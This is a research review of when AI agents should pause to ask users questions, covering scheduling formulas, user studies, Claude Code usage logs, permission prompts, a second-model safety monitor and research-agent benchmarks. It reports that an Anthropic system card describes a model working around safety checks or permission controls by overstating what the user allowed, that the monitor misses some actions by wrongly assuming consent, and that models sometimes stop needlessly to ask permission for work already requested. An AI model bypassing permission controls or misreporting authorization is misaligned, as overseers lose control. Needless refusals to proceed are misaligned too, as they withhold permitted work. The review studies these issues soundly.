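The main experiment used a web page that imitated an agent. It showed a message that the agent was working, then prepared screenshots of its steps, so that the agent's speed and mistakes were the same for everyone. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, did each of three kinds of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. The mistake was in the same place both times.

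| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Reduction in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |
| All tasks | – | – | 13.54% |

Average completion time fell from 265 to 229 seconds. Afterward, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

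Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The comparison may overstate the average benefit, since its 144 pairs of trials all seem to have contained a mistake. (Each participant also did one trial without a mistake, so they wouldn't expect one every time.) At the study's success rates, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and in those the extra checks would only take up time. But first mistakes may come early more often in real work than they did in the study, which would increase the benefit.

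Nearly all the time saved came from the agent redoing less work while the participant watched. Diagnosis took only 22 seconds of an average trial, so cutting it by 17% saved the user about four seconds, and confirmations took longer in total than before. A user who has left an agent to work for three hours isn't waiting in the same way, and may care more about how often it calls them back. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a web agent's work afterward, similarly argues that checks during the work keep users involved when they delegated the task to save effort and attention.

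The experiment also didn't compare the calculated schedule with other intermediate schedules. The researchers did that only in simulation, where the calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best of many random ones. Simply choosing a sensible number of checks may therefore provide most of the benefit, at least when the steps are about equally reliable. The simulation used the same assumptions as the formula, so it couldn't show whether those assumptions hold for real agents and users.

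### Mistakes the agent doesn't suspect

A scheduled check happens even when the agent is confident, which matters because agents often overlook their own mistakes. In the study of eight people, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. For example, one agent's log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. An agent relying on its log would have no reason to ask about the date, and a second model reading only the log would have no reason to flag it, but a user could see the error on the screen.

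Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar weakness in 95 failed runs by teams of agents working on research questions and programming. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. In 56 runs, retrying from an earlier point would have repeated the mistake, because it was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. This supports having the user correct the agent before it redoes the work.

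*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failures on long tasks to a single early mistake that the agent can't see, rather than to a higher rate of mistakes. The timing is clearest in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the analysis of failed coding runs used to argue for HiSentinel. On a typical failed run, a check around step 10 would come several steps before anything looked wrong, while the agent could still recover.

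It is less certain that a person would catch the mistake at that point. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a model labeled the runs, and by its labels human review could have caught the error in only 33% of them, compared with 74% for an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored. These estimates are untested, because nobody reran the agents with either kind of check.

### Whether users recognize a mistake

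The formula assumes that users always recognize a wrong result, but people who review code often don't. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on six short tasks. In some, the agent's code had a defect that the available tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

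Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In the scheduling experiment, confirmations took an average of 32 seconds per trial. Checking code properly could take much longer, and the best schedule would then have fewer confirmations.

Missed mistakes also make the formula misleading, as the last step of the example shows. If the user catches only 39% of mistakes, the equation becomes:

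T = 1 + 0.15 × 0.39 × (2 + T)

The expected time drops from 1.53 to 1.19, which would be an improvement for a program that minimizes only time, but about one job in ten now ends with a mistake the user has approved.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In one task, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price and made up an estimate in six runs, but only three participants noticed. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make their judgments meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident when they missed an error.

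Some of those participants also changed their goals after seeing part of the result. This conflicts with another of the formula's assumptions, that a step stays correct once the user has verified it. The billing user, for example, might approve the export function and notice the problem with canceled invoices only after seeing the first real file. The agent would then have to revise work that the schedule treats as finished.

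### Why software projects are harder to schedule

A shopping list shows roughly how many steps a task will take and what each one involves. But a coding agent often can't predict whether a repair will take 20 actions or 80. Zhou and colleagues allow the program to recalculate the schedule when the plan changes, but the plan must still have a predictable number of steps. Developers could schedule checks around larger stages, such as the design, the first working version and the final tests, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

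Mistakes in code also don't always persist until the user steps in. An agent can run the tests, see an error and fix it. Some of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* recovered from errors that could have ruined them. If agents often correct themselves, the formula overestimates the value of stopping to ask. It also assumes that the agent must redo everything after the first mistake, although only some of that work may depend on the mistake.

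When a mistake can't be undone, the formula underestimates the harm because it measures only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for other kinds of harm and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The billing agent would then always stop before switching the accountants' nightly transfer, much as commercial products make an agent ask permission before certain actions.

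### Longer intervals for more reliable agents

As agents make fewer mistakes, the best schedule has fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step image-editing job, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent with a per-step success rate of 70% or lower needed a check after nearly every step. The number of checks began to fall quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

A simpler formula for the best interval comes from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. It assumes that a checker inspects the work every k steps and that the agent redoes all k steps if any of them is wrong. For a job of n steps, the expected cost is:

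T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

Here c is the cost of a check, measured in steps, and ε is the chance of an error at each step. The first factor is the number of segments, the second is the cost of doing and checking one segment, and the third is the average number of attempts until a segment has no errors. The interval with the lowest cost is:

k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

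When errors are rare and checks impose little burden, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε), so an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors should work about ten times as long before each check.

In the invoice example, suppose each action takes one minute and each check takes ten, so c is 10.

| Chance of an error at each step | Best interval |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 steps |
| 1% | 27 steps |
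| 0.1% | 95 steps |

With an error rate of 0.1%, the best interval is longer than the whole 80-step job, so the user would check only the finished export.

The researchers tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model made an error on 4.9% of steps. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the intervals they tried, the ones that took the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. But the checker was a program that never missed an error, so the test supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that people would check well at those intervals.

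### Learning the inputs from logs

Developers can estimate most of the formula's inputs from records of earlier work, without training the agent. Timestamps show how long the agent takes to redo a step and how long users take to confirm or diagnose one. Zhou and colleagues estimated the users' times in a pilot with ten people and updated the estimates during the study.

Success rates can vary by type of step, and the researchers suggest estimating each one with a Beta distribution, which amounts to counting successes and failures. The program starts with counts from a benchmark and adds each new result. If it starts with 17 successes and 3 failures for database edits, its estimate is 17/20, or 85%. Ten more successes would raise this to 27/30, or 90%, and the program would complete more steps between checks. A new tool or a redesigned website could quickly make the counts outdated.

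These counts are accurate only if users catch the agent's errors. If a user approves a wrong step, the program records a success. Suppose an agent makes an error on 15% of its steps, but users catch only 39% of those errors. The recorded error rate would be about 6%. With the simpler formula and a check that takes as long as ten steps, the recommended interval would rise from about four steps to about nine. Users would then have more work to review at each check and could miss even more errors. To correct the estimates, developers could trace bug reports and reversed changes back to the steps that caused them and count those steps as failures.

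## How often Claude Code stops to ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code to compare how often the agent stops to ask with how often its users interrupt it. On the most complex jobs, the agent asked more than twice as often as users interrupted. In benchmarks, agents rarely ask. The two findings seem to conflict, but only about one stop in eight was to clarify a vague request, and the logs don't show whether the stops came at a good moment.

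### What Anthropic counted

The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, so its models are now old. It compares questions and interruptions across 500,000 interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Claude judged how complex each session's goal was and why the work stopped. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check those judgments, though they compared some with internal data.

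A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026, after which the longest turns became slightly shorter. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed as well as better models.

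When a question comes at the 45-second median, the user is probably still at the keyboard, and the exchange is closer to ordinary conversation than to a check-in on a long job. Anthropic breaks down the question rate by goal complexity but not by turn length, so the study doesn't show how often Claude stops to ask half an hour into its work.

A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows more clearly what happens between messages, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions after each user message, far fewer than in most of the benchmark runs. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when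 the user kept control of the details.

### Why Claude stopped and why users interrupted

On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's article on the study. On the simplest goals, Claude asked less than half as often.

Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But turns on complex goals probably contain more actions, and so more chances to ask. The study doesn't report how often Claude asks per action, and that rate could be lower on complex goals. For example, if a complex turn has three times as many actions as a simple one but ends in a question only twice as often, Claude asks less often per action.

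The table gives the common reasons for both kinds of stop.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
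| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most benchmarks study only the 13%. Another third of the stops were for test results or access, which the agent often couldn't have obtained by itself, however well it judged its own uncertainty. The largest group is hard to interpret because it would include the billing agent asking the user to choose between the two rounding rules, but also asking them to choose between two ways to organize the code that made no difference to them.

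In some of the interruptions, the user probably supplied a fact that the agent could have asked for. The 32% doesn't show how often this happened, because it also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes.

### More automatic approval, but also more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

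Anthropic interprets this to mean that people come to trust the agent with individual actions, and instead supervise it by watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are also consistent with several other explanations.

One explanation is that users raise the same objections in a different way. At the time, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default, so a new user who disliked an action could refuse it when asked. Someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt instead. Interruptions could therefore nearly double even if no one watched more closely.

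Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which lead to more interruptions. And because they are such heavy users, they may have preferred automatic approval from the first week. The analysis by experience includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Both rates are higher among experienced users, but the data don't distinguish between these explanations. To distinguish between them, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and compare their interruptions on similar tasks with and without automatic approval. It would also help to know whether users' reasons for interrupting change with experience, since stopping a slow agent isn't necessarily good supervision. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted, and the logs don't show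 whether they were watching and satisfied or away.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't contradict the others, because they follow a workforce over time and count interventions per session, but they show that more use doesn't always bring more intervention.

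### Permission prompts and the people who click through them

Permission prompts are separate because the product's rules trigger them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The 11% of stops in the study that were for approval probably don't include these prompts, because Anthropic sampled completed turns and the prompts appear mid-turn.

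Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

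Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline suggests that each needless prompt makes people less likely to catch a dangerous command. The calculated schedule of confirmations doesn't account for this effect.

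Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often than commands do. Either way, asking users to approve a plan often changes what the agent does next.

### Replacing the prompts with a second model

Anthropic responded by reducing the number of prompts. In March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a preview of auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. If that model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August.

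Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment with testers. It did slightly worse in an earlier Anthropic test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the second model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

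This system can't replace clarification questions. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without review, so nothing would stop the billing agent from writing the wrong rounding rule into the export function. The second model would be more likely to step in if the agent tried to switch the accountants' nightly transfer, because its default rules cover changes to live systems. As the fixed prompts disappear, more of the remaining check-ins depend on the agent's own judgment.

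### What developers tell their models about stopping

Developers' guides for recent models focus more on needless stops than on missing questions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the version before the current Fable 5.2, says the model sometimes ends a long task early to ask permission for a step the user had already requested. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could change the result, so it can stop when the user expects it to continue. Neither guide reports how often these stops happen.

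Both companies suggest instructions that developers can add. The shortest, in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, tells the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or something that only the user can provide. That guide and the one for Fable 5.1 also offer a longer instruction for unattended work, which tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer during the task. In the newer guide, Anthropic says that this statement accounts for much of the instruction's effect, but warns that the instruction can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, a trade-off that developers have to test themselves.

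The guide for Fable 5.1 also covers questions that come up partway through a task, which is unusual in material on check-ins. The model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It should then state an assumption and continue, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, in which case it should ask at the end of the turn. The billing agent would build the parts of the export that don't involve rounding before asking about the rounding rule. By the reasoning behind Gulati and colleagues' inequality, the answer would be just as useful at that point, because none of the finished work depends on it.

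A user who is present would get the result sooner if the agent asked right away and, while waiting, did the work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra already tends to ask questions without stopping work.

OpenAI's suggested wording about approvals is riskier. The model is supposed to finish all the work already authorized before asking, so that the user approves something concrete. This works for switching the nightly transfer, because the user can inspect the finished export first. But the instruction also applies to clarifying questions, so an agent that follows it literally could build the whole export on a guess about rounding and ask only afterward, which was the most wasteful choice in the earlier example.

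Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* recommends that users have Claude interview them about ambiguities, one question at a time. It also includes sample prompts for having Claude build a mock-up with invented data before it changes the real application. A mock-up can bring out requirements that the user hasn't thought of, like the one about canceled invoices, while changes are still easy to make. But the user has to think of asking for either kind of check-in.

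Exceeding what a user has authorized is a different failure from asking too little, and developers measure it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks or faulty permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean dozens in a million. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took significantly fewer potentially destructive actions, including unauthorized transactions and data loss, than GPT-5.6 Sol.

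A model can therefore stop too often and still fail to ask questions it should. For example, it may request permission for work the user has plainly ordered, then guess a rounding rule the user never mentioned.

### Why the benchmarks find so few questions

A rough calculation removes much of the apparent conflict between the logs and the benchmarks. Claude stopped in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals. If 13% of those stops were to clarify a vague request, as in the whole sample, such questions ended only about 2% of those turns, and a four-turn session would have about an 8% chance of including at least one. This is close to the rate in three of *AM-Bench*'s four scaffolds, where agents asked in roughly one run in ten. The match is partly coincidence, because every one of those runs had a planted gap and many real sessions have none. Claude may therefore ask about a larger share of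 real gaps than the calculation suggests.

Other differences also make questions more likely in real use than in benchmarks. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, while the benchmarks include models from companies that may not train for this. Claude Code has a planning mode that invites the user to comment, whereas many test prompts don't mention asking at all. Real users are often at the keyboard, so answering a question takes them little effort. Their work also requires passwords and test results that self-contained benchmark tasks don't need.

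An agent can stop to ask in one turn out of six and still miss the facts that decide whether its work is correct. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 solved very few HiL-Bench tasks in Claude Code with its default prompts.

### Why logs can't judge the timing

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The logs record the questions Claude asked but not the ones it should have asked. A wrong guess shows up in the logs only if the user notices it, and the experiment with testers suggests that users overlook a lot.

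Even when a question is logged, the right time to ask it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the billing agent asks about rounding at step 60 and then rewrites half the export. We can tell from the log that the question came too late to prevent the rewrite, but not whether the agent could have discovered the two rules at step 10, or whether asking then would have interrupted the user about something the next file explained.

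A company with this much traffic could run an experiment to test whether the agent should send a question immediately or first finish the work that doesn't depend on the answer. The company could randomly assign each question to one of these two timings, then compare how long users took to reply, how much code the agent rewrote and how often users later reversed the result. The experiment would cover only questions the agent raised.

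## Research agents that work after the user has left

A coding agent gets regular evidence about its work because tests fail and programs crash. A research agent often has no comparable evidence. It can misunderstand what the user needs and still produce a polished report with good sources. The user usually sees only the report and may not notice the wrong assumption behind it.

The question can also change as the agent finds evidence. Suppose a user wants advice on insuring a first car, with theft cover as an extra. Partway through, the agent learns that standard policies already include theft cover. The user might now prefer a cheaper policy, or different extras for the same money. The agent couldn't have known to ask about this before it started.

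No published experiment appears to show a research agent learning when to pause and ask the user questions like this. Sun and colleagues trained a model to ask about vague research requests more often, but for most users the reward did not depend on when it asked. More recent studies cover what agents do when nobody can answer, how people step in, and whether existing models ask.

### Similar searches, different advice

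*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received a task and some facts about the user, then worked without further contact. Each task had two versions of the user that differed in one fact. In a car insurance task, for example, the user lives in Hangzhou in one version and Nanjing in the other. The main experiment had 24 tasks, five models (including Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6) and 272 runs.

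A separate model read each agent's search requests, saved drafts and final report. It judged whether they fitted the first version of the user, the second, both or neither. It read everything twice, with the two versions in opposite orders, and the researchers left a case unresolved if the two readings disagreed. They then compared the reports from each pair of runs:

contrast = (score of the report for user 1 − score of the report for user 2) ÷ 2

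A report scores 1 if its main advice fits user 1, −1 if it fits user 2, and 0 if it fits both or neither. The contrast is therefore 1 when each report fits its own user and −1 when each fits the other user. For search requests, the researchers averaged the scores within each run.

In one pair of car insurance runs, none of the six searches mentioned Hangzhou or Nanjing, so the contrast for searches was 0. But one report priced the policy for Hangzhou and the other for Nanjing, so the contrast for reports was 1. Across all tasks, the average contrast was 0.15 for searches and 0.83 for final reports. These averages aren't on the same scale, but reports often differed even when the searches showed no contrast. The researchers could compare the reports in 28 such pairs, and 27 of those differed in the expected direction.

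The method detects whether a fact about the user affects the advice, not how well the advice meets the user's needs. A report could use the right city and still recommend a poor policy. Only 63% of the pairs had final reports with usable judgments. If all the other pairs had gone completely wrong, the average contrast would be 0.17. People checked the judging model on only 13 items, and the paper's figures for 312 items are scaled up from those. Many of the runs were short, with just three searches each in the car insurance example.

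### What this suggests about pausing

Liu and colleagues didn't test pauses, and their agents had the relevant facts from the start. Even so, the results suggest that an agent can sometimes learn a personal detail late without wasting much work. If the car insurance agent had learned the city after its last search, its searches would have been just as useful. An answer that changes the question, such as what to do about theft cover, would be more likely to require new searches. Learning personal details late could still waste some work, since an exploratory analysis found that agents often divided their searches among the same topics differently for different users.

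Showing the user a draft could bring out new requirements, as code reviews did in *SWE-INTERACT*. But in 84 of the 86 runs that included both searches and a saved draft, these agents saved the first draft only after the last search. By then the user could still correct the advice easily, but any request that needed more evidence would send the agent back to searching.

A draft would at least give the user a good idea of the final advice. The researchers compared 41 drafts that fitted the right user with final reports whose text differed from the drafts, and 39 of those reports still fitted that user. In one of the two exceptions, a draft about business degrees based its advice on the user being 40 to 45, while the final report mentioned the age only as background.

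Search requests are a less reliable sign that an agent has misunderstood the user. One agent looked up American law degrees for a user who wanted an exchange program that would help them find a job at home, but it then ranked destinations by how much they would help with that job search. A user watching the searches might have interrupted it unnecessarily.

The researchers also had the program remind the agent, once during a run, to reread the user's information and check its next decision against it. They couldn't establish any benefit, so there is no evidence yet that an agent checking its own notes can replace a check-in with the user.

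### Two pilots outside the main results

Before the main study, Liu and colleagues ran two pilots that they don't count among their findings. Both used one user and one task, a six-month plan to improve communication between a parent and a child.

In the first pilot, a DeepSeek model received the user's information followed by varying amounts of filler text. The user had said that reading picture books at home hadn't worked. The model recalled this correctly every time, regardless of the amount of filler. But when it had to choose which activity to leave out of the plan, its accuracy fell from 100% without filler to 20% with 180,000 tokens of it. This was the only one of the five decisions tested that got much worse, so the result may be unusual, but it shows that an agent can remember an answer and still fail to use it.

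In the second pilot, which is more relevant to timing, the researchers stopped an agent after 4, 8, 16 or 24 actions and told it to deliver the plan immediately. A model playing the user rated how well each plan suited them. The average scores were 0.89, 0.86, 0.95 and 0.95, respectively. Plans that the agent finished without being stopped scored 0.91.

An agent might therefore be able to show the user a useful draft after four actions, when changes are still easy to make. The researchers point out that the agent may not have worked out these plans before it was asked for them. A plan written on demand would still be enough for a check-in. But each average comes from ten plans or fewer, and the ratings don't show whether the plans were based on good evidence.

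### Ten weeks of experiments without a question

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave an agent the much longer job of improving an image-recognition network with an unusual design. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments over about ten weeks, using about 2,400 hours of GPU time. Unlike most research for a report, this work had a clear test. After each experiment, the agent kept its change if accuracy improved and undid it if not.

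The researchers recorded every human intervention.

| When | What the researchers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gave the agent a question, design limits and a budget | The agent began its experiments |
| Phase 1 | Told it to end its turn after submitting a job, not keep checking the queue | It got control back when each job finished |
| End of phase 1 | Gave it access to research papers, required it to draw on them, and allowed code changes | Experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76% |
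| Before phase 2 | Moved it to a larger network and harder images, and told it to retune its settings | It reversed several earlier choices |
| Phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes | No separate effect reported |
| Phase 2 | Made it read its full log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document | No separate effect reported |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold ideas and a check for novelty, and listed five possible directions | It tried versions of all five |
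| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of images | Two of 18 experiments improved accuracy |
| End | Stopped the project | The run ended with the agent on another plateau |

The agent didn't ask for any of these interventions. At least four were responses to its behavior, one to its constant checking of the queue and three to periods when its experiments had mostly stopped helping. The others were mainly the researchers' decisions about the project's scale and rules.

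It would have been sensible for the agent to ask for help when its progress plateaued. In the last 29 experiments of phase 1, it found only six improvements, all of them small. At the project's median run time of 2.5 hours per experiment, 29 experiments take about three days. In phase 3, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same idea without consulting anyone.

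The agent's procedure had no step for asking, so this doesn't show that it was incapable of asking. A program could also have detected the plateau without any learning. If about a third of experiments normally succeed, as in the first two phases, the chance of ten failures in a row is less than 2% (⅔ to the power of 10). The program could pause at that point and send the researchers a summary, though nobody has tested such a rule here.

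It is also unclear how much each intervention helped. After the agent gained access to papers, 38% of its experiments succeeded, compared with 21% of the previous 29. But it gained permission to change the code at the same time, and there was only one run.

### Letting users interrupt

In that project, people had to notice the plateaus themselves. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of research agents, all of whom wanted to steer the agent while it worked. One had noticed agents going off course and said, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path." Another sometimes wanted the agent to search more broadly, or to follow up something important it had just found. Participants suggested letting users pause the research, change its priorities or add requirements.

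They also had trouble following what the agent was doing, which makes it hard to choose a good moment to interrupt. Pan and colleagues therefore built a system that displays the agent's steps and sources and has a stop button. Fifteen people who tried it rated its support for steering 4.4 out of 5 on average. They didn't do the same tasks with another system for comparison, and the researchers ran their performance benchmarks without interruptions. The study therefore shows that people like being able to steer, but it didn't test whether steering produces better research.

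*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report from the Apodex team, describes a system that can take a new message without discarding valid work. A lead agent divides the job among other agents and keeps a list of tasks and their dependencies. When the user corrects a fact, the lead agent revises the tasks that depend on it, notifies the agents working on them and leaves the other tasks unchanged. In the car insurance example, a new city would change the price estimates but not a comparison of nationwide roadside assistance.

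The message reaches the lead agent before its next step, even if that agent is waiting for results. The other agents keep working. If the user asks for a different final product, the system treats the request as a new task but keeps whatever is still valid.

Apodex trained its model on examples of interruptions, including corrections, new files, changed deadlines, questions about progress and unrelated remarks. The model therefore practices responding to interruptions, but the user still decides when to interrupt. Apodex's report lists response to intervention as something to measure but gives no score for it. Its results cover performance on finished tasks and the general quality of the agents' work.

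In one of its examples, agents had to measure the intensity of two fluorescent stains in microscope images and compare two groups of samples. One agent averaged each stain only over the pixels where it appeared, and found almost no difference between the groups. Another averaged both stains over the whole tissue area, and found a ratio 2.4 times as high in one group as in the other. The agents could have asked the user which area to average over.

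A third agent tested both methods. The first method's result reversed when the brightness threshold changed slightly, so the agent chose the second, and the final report disclosed the rejected method. This was reasonable, but the user may have had a standard laboratory method in mind. The disagreement appeared only after two agents had measured the same images, so asking the user at the start would probably not have revealed it.

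### Whether search agents ask

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which tests whether agents ask about ambiguities they encounter during a search. The researchers took questions that require several searches in sequence and replaced specific details with vaguer ones. For example, a question might ask who wrote the music for a director's film from the 2010s when the director made three films in that decade. The agent has to ask which film the user means before it can look for the composer.

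The benchmark has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities. Some descriptions fit several people or things, some fit several versions, some leave a ranking criterion open, and some are factually wrong. At each stage, the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. The researchers tested 11 models, all now old, first with a neutral prompt and then with one that warned of possible ambiguity.

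| Average for the ten models with both results | Neutral prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 28.6% | 33.7% |
| Stages completed | 50.1% | 57.6% |
| F1 for detecting ambiguity | 45.3% | 64.9% |
| Questions to the user per task | 0.55 | 1.05 |

Each task has an average of 2.2 ambiguities, so the models asked about fewer than half of them even after the warning. When they did ask, their questions were usually good. With the neutral prompt, 79% to 95% were judged accurate, depending on the model. The main weakness was in deciding to ask. Agents often searched again instead, though more searching can't reveal which film the user has in mind. Tao and colleagues found that repeated searching often did worse than guessing.

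Detecting more ambiguities didn't always produce more correct answers. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose from 48.9% to 68.9%, but its share of correct answers fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. As in HiL-Bench, an agent can fail because of a single gap it doesn't ask about.

DiscoBench comes closer to testing timing than most coding benchmarks because it scores whether agents detect ambiguity at each stage. But the researchers didn't supply the same answer at different stages to measure how much delay hurts the results, and they didn't train models to ask sooner.
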